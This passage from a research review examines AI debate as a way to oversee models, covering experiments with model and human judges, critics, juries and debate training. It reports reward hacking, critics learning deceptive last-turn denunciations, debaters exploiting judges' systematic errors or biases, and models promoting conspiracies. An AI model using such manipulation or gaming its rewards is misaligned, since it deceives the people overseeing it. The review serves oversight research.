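The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution. Two shorter versions leave out the speeches. The judge sees only the solution in one, and also sees the critic's first assessment in the other.

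The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so the critic had no text to quote that the judge couldn't see.

Plain accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts nearly everything, so Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1. For the solutions that the judge calls right, precision $P$ is the share that really are right. Recall $R$ is the share of all the right solutions that the judge calls right. F1 combines the two:

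$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The researchers calculate F1 in the same way for wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions but 0 for wrong ones, because it never rejects any, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the 70 right solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%, only a little higher, but a macro-F1 of 0.76.

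The table shows how often the debaters' model and the judge could solve the problems on their own, and how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with open consultancy.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debaters solve | Judge solves | Change in macro-F1 (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | below 0.001 |
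| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 0.93 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. For the other two, Elasky and colleagues can rule out a large benefit, but not a gain of less than about three to five points.

The size of the gain is less certain than the p-values suggest. Elasky and colleagues had instructed the judge of the large Qwen pairing to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to test the program independently. When they removed these instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 with consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 with debate. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 (still p < 0.001), and they consider 7.3 the more reliable estimate. They didn't repeat the ARC-AGI-2 experiments with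 simpler instructions, which might shrink those gains too.

A debate also uses more computation than a consultancy. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. Adding the second consultant made no significant difference for the large Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the small one. One-sided advocacy apparently can't replace a critic, at least on the programming problems.

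### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Judges make two kinds of mistake, and the critic mainly reduced one of them. The table gives each as a share of all solutions.

| Judge | Wrong accepted, solution only | Wrong accepted, consultancy | Wrong accepted, debate | Right rejected, solution only | Right rejected, consultancy | Right rejected, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
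| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% | 10.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% | 21.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 13.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 7.5% |

For the three judges that benefited, debate cut endorsements of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. About 26% of the large Qwen model's programs were wrong, so its judge accepted roughly three fifths of the wrong programs after a consultancy and one third after a debate. If the verdicts served as rewards in training, accepting a wrong solution would teach the model to produce more like it.

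On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 rejected far fewer right grids after reading a proposer's explanation, probably because it described a rule that they had failed to work out themselves. But they also accepted more wrong grids, because a wrong rule can sound plausible too. Adding a critic removed much of this increase in wrong grids accepted while keeping the benefit of the explanation.

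As a judge, Opus 4.5 still accepted slightly more wrong solutions after debate than when it saw only the solution. But its total error rate fell from 37.0% to 19.3%, because it rejected almost no correct solutions after debate. A researcher who compared debate only with consultancy would conclude that the critic made this judge more sceptical, although the debate as a whole made it less sceptical than it was when it saw only the solution.

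These results also depend on a reliable answer key. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the supposedly wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to errors in the benchmark. In one task, the description implied a list of ten items but the test required nine, so debaters could soundly defend a program that failed the test. Their review, done largely by models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

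### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that a debate helps when two conditions hold:

- The critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The next table gives the evidence for both. The accuracy figures are calculated from the study's error rates. The last two columns show how often a correct verdict came from a judge that had done some of its own checking, such as tracing the program on an example.

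| Judge | Accuracy, judge with solution only | Accuracy, critic | Accuracy, judge after debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 78% | 89% | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 83% | 80% | 83% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75% | 76% | 78% | 67% | 53% |

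In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge had been with the solution alone. In the others, the critic was about as accurate as the judge or slightly worse. The critic's model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage wasn't enough to make debate help.

One successful debate concerned a program for building a tree, a branching network of points, with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. When the judge in the large Qwen pairing saw only the solution, it tried the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with $n$ points has a total of at least $2n - 1$, but the program rejected only totals below $n$. The judge worked through this claim, made up its own test,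 and rejected the program because it would build a tree with a total of 5 when asked for three points and a total of 3.

The gpt-oss judge did the opposite in another programming debate. In its last speech, the critic correctly identified zero as an input on which the program gave the wrong answer. The program would print 4 instead of the correct answer, 1, though the critic wrongly said it would print 0. The judge wrote a table that wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

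Checking can also introduce errors. In one case, the large Qwen pairing's judge rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved, because of a supposed bug that the line just before it already prevented. Mistakes like this led the researchers to try the simpler instructions.

The critics approved a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of cases, depending on the pairing. They objected to a correct ARC-AGI-2 grid in at most 1.7% of cases, but to a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7%. A false claim about what a program does can easily seem plausible to a judge that can't run it.

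Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone, or whether both just reflect the use of more capable models in the successful pairings. The evidence on checking is also weaker than the accuracy figures, because Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, no person verified its labels, and it read only a sample of the transcripts for the programming problems.

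The two conditions fit the earlier results fairly well. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, the debaters had no advantage over the judge, and in the logic puzzles the judge failed to use a correct objection. But Kenton and colleagues assigned opposing sides to their debaters, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their comparison of critic and judge doesn't apply directly to that kind of debate.

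After the successful debates, the judges were about as accurate as the critics, so the researchers could have used the critics' verdicts without a judge. In oversight, a separate judge is valuable mainly when the critic might be dishonest, but the researchers told every critic in this study to assess the solution correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can adopt a well-meaning expert's opinion, but it did not test whether the judge would notice a critic that was trying to mislead it.

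### What the rebuttals added

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. For the three judges that gained from debate, Elasky and colleagues found no significant difference in macro-F1 between the full debate and that assessment alone. The large Qwen pairing scored 0.833 with the full debate and 0.846 with the assessment but no speeches.

The speeches also changed few individual verdicts. The judge reached the same verdict with and without them on 96.3% of problems for the large Qwen pairing, 99.2% for Gemini and 94.1% for Opus. They influenced the four-billion-parameter Qwen judge more, switching 104 of its verdicts from reject to accept and 28 from accept to reject, but its error rate hardly changed.

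On the programming problems, the full debate used roughly 60,000 tokens per problem for the large Qwen pairing, compared with 31,000 for the short version. For a single verdict, it is probably better to stop after one independent critique. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to judging finished solutions, since speeches that don't change a verdict might still be useful in training.

Irving and colleagues hoped that rebuttals would narrow the dispute, but in these debates the critic could often name a failing input or a broken rule immediately, which left little for rebuttals to narrow. The result may not apply to longer arguments where the critic has to find the error in stages, as in the example of the 1,024 transactions.

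### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

If a critic helps by knowing more than the judge, a better judge should need it less. Elasky and colleagues tested this by giving the large Qwen pairing's debates to a judge as large as the debaters, with the original instructions. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 with consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 with debate, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. When the larger judge also had the simpler instructions, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be chance.

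Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap over a wider range of models, from a three-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. Each model had a general score, based on how often people preferred its answers, and separate scores for judging debates and for misleading judges. The probability that a judge picks the right side is then

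$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_D - E_J)/400}}$$

where $E_J$ is the judge's score at judging and $E_D$ is the debaters' score at misleading.

On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges as debaters. On the fourth, scores for both changed little. Since the same model argued both sides, a stronger debater improved the case for the right answer about as much as the case for the wrong one. This result is less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, an effect that Kenton and colleagues found to be small. The measurements are rough because each set had only 20 questions.

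Engels and colleagues then used these scores to estimate how well oversight would work in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, until the chain reaches the most capable model. Every stage has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Two stages that each work 80% of the time give a 64% chance of success overall.

Debate had an estimated 51.7% chance of success when the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model was 400 points. For three other tests, which included finding malicious code and stopping a simulated AI from escaping, the estimates were between 9.4% and 13.5%. The chance of success generally fell as the gap widened. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time in a single debate, while random play almost never succeeds in the other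 tests. The figures are also projections, which assume that the trends in the scores continue and that each stage is independent of the others.

A wide gap can make a critic more valuable and still make oversight less likely to succeed. Elasky and colleagues measure how much a critic adds, which can be more when the judge is weak. Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight works at all, and it fails more often with a weak judge. Qwen3.5 35B needed the critic but was able to check it, so it did almost as well with debate as the much larger judge. Qwen3 4B had plenty of room to improve, but its critic was hardly more accurate than it was, and it often didn't check what the critic said.

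## Human judges and panels of judges

Irving and colleagues designed debate for a human judge. The first two experiments to test it with people answering reading questions found no benefit, but a third found a clear benefit a year later.

### Readers with and without the text

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had only a short time to scan the text read both arguments before choosing an answer, but the arguments didn't make them more accurate.

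With only one argument per side, neither side can answer the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters, who would want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

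Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could look at the story. They always saw the passages the writers had quoted, but only sometimes saw the arguments. They were right 72.2% of the time with both rounds of arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. When Parrish and colleagues changed the incentives so that judges should answer only if they were at least 75% sure, the judges abstained more often, and the arguments still made no significant difference.

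Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could quote short extracts, and the judge could question them and decide when to stop. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04).

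Several differences in design could explain the contrast. Judges who can read the story need a debater less, and those in the two-turn study were already right about three quarters of the time. Judges who couldn't read it started close to 50%. The earlier writers also knew that nobody would challenge their last argument, whereas Michael's debaters had to expect another round as long as the judge was unconvinced. The earlier judges also couldn't ask questions. Michael and colleagues changed all of these at once, so the experiment can't show which change made the difference.

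The two teams also used different baselines, so both results could be right. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to the story and the quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts are better than one expert who is wrong half the time, and they had no condition with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues later found that model judges did best with quotations and no arguments.

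Accuracy alone understates how badly consultancy served these judges. Each judge ended by giving a probability for each answer, and received the score

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge extended the session. Someone who says 50% immediately and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so the typical judge of a consultancy would have scored higher by declining to listen. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extending a session, since consultancies lasted four rounds on average and debates 2.7.

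With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor liar, fooling the judge 13% of the time as a dishonest consultant, compared with 40% for people. It also kept repeating the same quotations. Michael and colleagues expect debate to become more useful as models get better at deceiving, and Khan and colleagues' results with more persuasive models are consistent with this.

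The study was small and not fully controlled. Only 19 people took part, six of them from the research team, and the consultancies started four months after the debates. In 46% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round.

### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject that people have opinions about, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question both copies.

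| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Both groups improved on their own first answers by about seven points after debate. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse.

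Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies, although it was only just good enough to be useful. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

In the consultancies, where the consultant had no opponent, judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, compared with 51% for judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for a wrong one. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but this may be partly because GPT-4o argued less well for claims that conflicted with the information it had.

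Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the same question directly. A model argued, unopposed, for or against a conspiracy theory. They conclude that misleading people is not inherently harder for a model than informing them. However, truth did better on some measures. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief, and they had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguments in favour had little.

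The same study found that a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversation. An opponent in a debate is there to provide roughly this kind of correction. Instructing the model to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. The proofs about debate assume that debaters can't forge evidence, and this result suggests that the assumption matters a great deal in practice. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

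### Ten unfamiliar topics

Maria Victoria Carro and her co-authors, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten topics that people have heard little about but can still guess at, such as mirror life, exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. They wrote ten pairs of statements for each topic, and each pair had one true statement and one false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges could see everything the debaters had. In the study, 507 people each judged a single case.

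Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. After the debate, they chose again.

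Among the 92 people who judged a debate and answered the same question twice, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The debate group began below chance, which makes this result harder to interpret, because guessing again at random would also have raised its score. But the pattern of switches suggests that guessing doesn't fully explain the gain. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. If people had switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, only 13 or 14 of the 23 switches would have been corrections.

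The judges' accuracy rose, but their final result of 53 right out of 92 was not reliably better than a coin toss. They finished nine percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be chance with so few people. The groups also weren't well matched, since 49% of the debate group started with the false general belief, compared with 40% of the consultancy group. People who started with that belief had the most to learn, and in the debate group their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, compared with 62% to 70% for the rest.

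Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people watched a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons, so this is not evidence of transfer. Carro and colleagues argue that these people were about as accurate as those who answered the same question twice. The uncertainty interval for that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit could be substantial or absent.

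### Model judges of the same debates

Language models judged the same debates, with mixed results.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
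| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |

People improved more than the models did, but every model except Gemma was far more accurate than they were, both before and after the debate. The study's title could give the mistaken impression that people made better judges. The models had probably seen many of these facts in training, so the debate could add little. Consultancy didn't help Claude Sonnet 4 either, lowering its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

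To make room for improvement, Carro and colleagues told the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the judge to answer from its assigned perspective and also to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that stayed wrong may have been following the first instruction.

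The claim that these judges were weaker than the debaters rests mainly on benchmark rankings. Carro and colleagues don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 could pick the true statement on its own, and a judge that starts at 93% accuracy may be no weaker than the debaters on these topics. Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic with no knowledge advantage over the judge shouldn't be expected to help. No domain expert checked the statements.

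### Errors that a debater can aim for

In all of these experiments, the judge's mistakes only lower average accuracy. They would do more damage if a debater could learn when the judge makes them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argue that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

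Suppose a judge is wrong about one claim in ten. Asking again will usually correct the mistakes if they are random, but not if the judge always gets the same claims wrong. A debater that knows which claims those are can steer the argument toward one of them. A recursive debate gives the debater many chances to do this because it keeps splitting claims into subclaims.

If three judges vote, and each is wrong about 10% of claims independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of claims. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong about 10%, and adding more judges who share those errors doesn't lower the figure. A jury whose members err independently therefore makes exploitable errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and a debater free to search might find those that remain.

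Human judges do make errors of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories that the judges had not read. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length, or to exploit people's tendency to cling to the first thing they hear. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

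Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (p = 0.002). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The average probably overstates the usual effect of such rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges toward the side using it and none away. They also told the models which techniques to use, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would discover them in training.

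Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the second pair may have been harder.

Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected, so this difference doesn't show that a warning would protect judges.

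### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. For human voting, they grouped people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 trios. The majority in these trios was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so that one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two who are 40% confident, raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement from before to after the debate was significant under both voting methods (p = 0.028).

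Weighting judgments by confidence made little difference. It produced 47 correct verdicts after the debate, compared with 45 for a plain majority, and was also two ahead before the debate. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. Whether confidence weighting of human judgments would improve the training of AI systems is on a list of open research questions from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute.

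Voting also makes the effect of debate look larger than it was for individuals. Across the three experiments that supplied the trios, about 48% of people were right before the debate and 59% after it. Majority voting lowers accuracy when individuals are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more often. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, very close to what the trios achieved.

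After the debate, groups of two to four people discussed it online for three to ten minutes. This did not make them more accurate (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their confidence rose. People who instead talked with two language models, each arguing for one side, improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Discussion could make panels of model judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one, with one side outnumbering the other by one. The majority held the false belief in half the panels, so accuracy started near 50%. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Most of the decline occurred in panels whose majority held the true belief, where accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%.

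Conformity of the kind seen in answer-sharing debates is part of the explanation. In panels of three that didn't need a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. But minority judges told to hold the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those told to hold the false belief gave up the wrong one 17.7% of the time. Conformity alone should not produce this gap, because the panels were symmetrical and it should hurt both sides equally.

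Carro and colleagues suggest either that the wrong positions were more persuasive or that the models committed more firmly to the false belief than to the true one. If the second explanation is correct, the result reflects the models' instructions and provides little evidence about argument. The asymmetry is also uncertain, because it was no longer significant after they adjusted for the judges' confidence (p = 0.22).

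Mixed panels did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006) in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, with each judge playing a person with a different background. Minority judges in these panels gave up wrong answers 27.8% of the time and right answers 11.1% of the time. Since the panels varied both the models and the personas, either could have caused the improvement.

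These results are limited but fit the argument of Voudouris, Witte and Akata. Copies of one model with the same false belief outvoted the judges who were right, and going from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy under any of the procedures. However, the debaters defended fixed statements and couldn't search for the jury's weak points. And although the argument for juries relies on independent votes from judges with different blind spots, Carro and colleagues never had the mixed panels of models vote without a discussion.

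## Training a proposer and a critic against each other

Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to hack the judge instead of arguing soundly. Training a critic alongside the proposer should make this harder, because the critic is rewarded for telling the judge what is wrong with the proposer's answer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model supplies the rewards that people would otherwise have to provide. The same laboratory's 2024 tests of weak judges involved no training.

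### One training step

The proposer and the critic share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions. One step goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, a weaker model, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, independently.
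4. The proposer's reward $r$ is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1 - r$. If six votes accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the shared weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely. The judge is frozen, which means that its own weights never change.

The program compares several responses to the same situation to determine which to encourage. It picks either the solution or the critique at random, generates several versions of that turn, and runs each one through to a verdict. Only these versions affect the weights, so each role gets about half of the training.

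Suppose the program has chosen the critique, and the solution is the night-train answer of nine hours and 35 minutes. If the critique points out the extra hour and seven of the eight votes go against the answer, the critic gets 0.875. If the critique is about the layout and only one vote goes against the answer, the critic gets 0.125. Training makes critiques like the first more likely. But if the solution had been right and a critique had won seven votes with an invented error, training would have made critiques like that more likely too. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key but used it only to measure progress, because the method is for tasks without one.

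After training, people use only the proposer's first answer. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that the critic may lie. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and judge the training by whether the proposer ends up giving correct answers.

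### Debaters trained on assigned sides

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters. The debaters argued assigned sides rather than acting as a proposer and a critic. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, then practised against itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The program continued the debate separately from each speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts.

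The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other saved versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version from before training. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy. When the researchers trained a consultant instead, the judge accepted its answer more often but became no more accurate.

The debaters seem to have improved by supplying more evidence. After self-play, their speeches quoted 96% more words from the story, while the trained consultant mostly repeated its earlier quotations. The debaters showed little sign of having learned to rebut each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both sides from consultants that had never seen each other's arguments. Debates with one turn per side worked as well as debates with two.

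With assigned sides, though, the debaters never chose their own answers.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a smaller experiment from 2026 in which the proposer did choose. Two copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played proposer and critic on the harder questions from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the model in four ways:

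- The proposer worked alone, and an answer key decided its reward.
- The proposer worked alone, and the judge decided its reward, as in open consultancy.
- The critic replied once before the judge decided.
- The critic replied, the proposer defended its solution, and the critic replied again.

The proposer became more accurate under all four methods. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate produced higher accuracy than consultancy and lower accuracy than the answer key. But each method was run only once, with a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the differences. The researchers had also put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. When a copy of Qwen judged instead, the four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

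The verdicts got worse even though the answers improved. In the longer debates, Llama's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct answers. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotional language. It had also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

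The proposer kept learning from such a judge because training depends on the differences between rewards, not on how high they are. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The proposer usually loses, but a right answer still earns 0.15 more on average than a wrong one, so training favors right answers. If the judge accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference would be 0.60 and the signal much clearer. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the difference would be zero and the proposer would learn nothing.

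### The same judge with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues gave the model more room to improve through training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used half of a set of AIME-like problems for training and the other half for testing. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

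To follow reward hacking, they tracked how closely the verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The judge accepts $a$ of the right answers and rejects $b$ of them. It accepts $c$ of the wrong answers and rejects $d$ of them. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

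Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation coefficient between acceptance and correctness is 0.52. If the proposer then learns to sound more convincing without solving more problems, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 0.70 to 0.93, while the coefficient would fall to 0.25.

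In training without a critic, the reward kept rising as the coefficient declined, while accuracy on the test problems rose to a peak and then fell. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off at its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

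Kenton and colleagues treat the result with the answer key as an approximate ceiling and report that debate closed 45% of the gap to it:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The 45% is rough because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's peak were at the lower end of its uncertainty range, 73.7%, the share would be 23%. If the peak with the answer key were at the lower end of its range, 75.9%, the share would be 66%. These ranges are themselves too narrow, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. The figures also pool four debate runs with different settings and three runs without a critic, while the ceiling comes from one run.

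The researchers consider the stable accuracy more important than the extra two points. They could find each run's peak only because they had an answer key. Someone training a model without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop, and without a critic, the model would get worse as its rewards went up.

Some of this stability might come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of the rate used in the runs without a critic, in order to keep two-player training stable. The proposer also received only half of the training examples. Both changes could delay reward hacking even if the critic contributed nothing, and the paper reports no run without a critic at the lower rate. In preliminary tests, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, which suggests that the trained critic does contribute,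 but it isn't clear whether those tests also used the lower rate.

Two other ways of protecting the judge failed. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because it chose for reasons other than correctness. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

### How a lone proposer won votes

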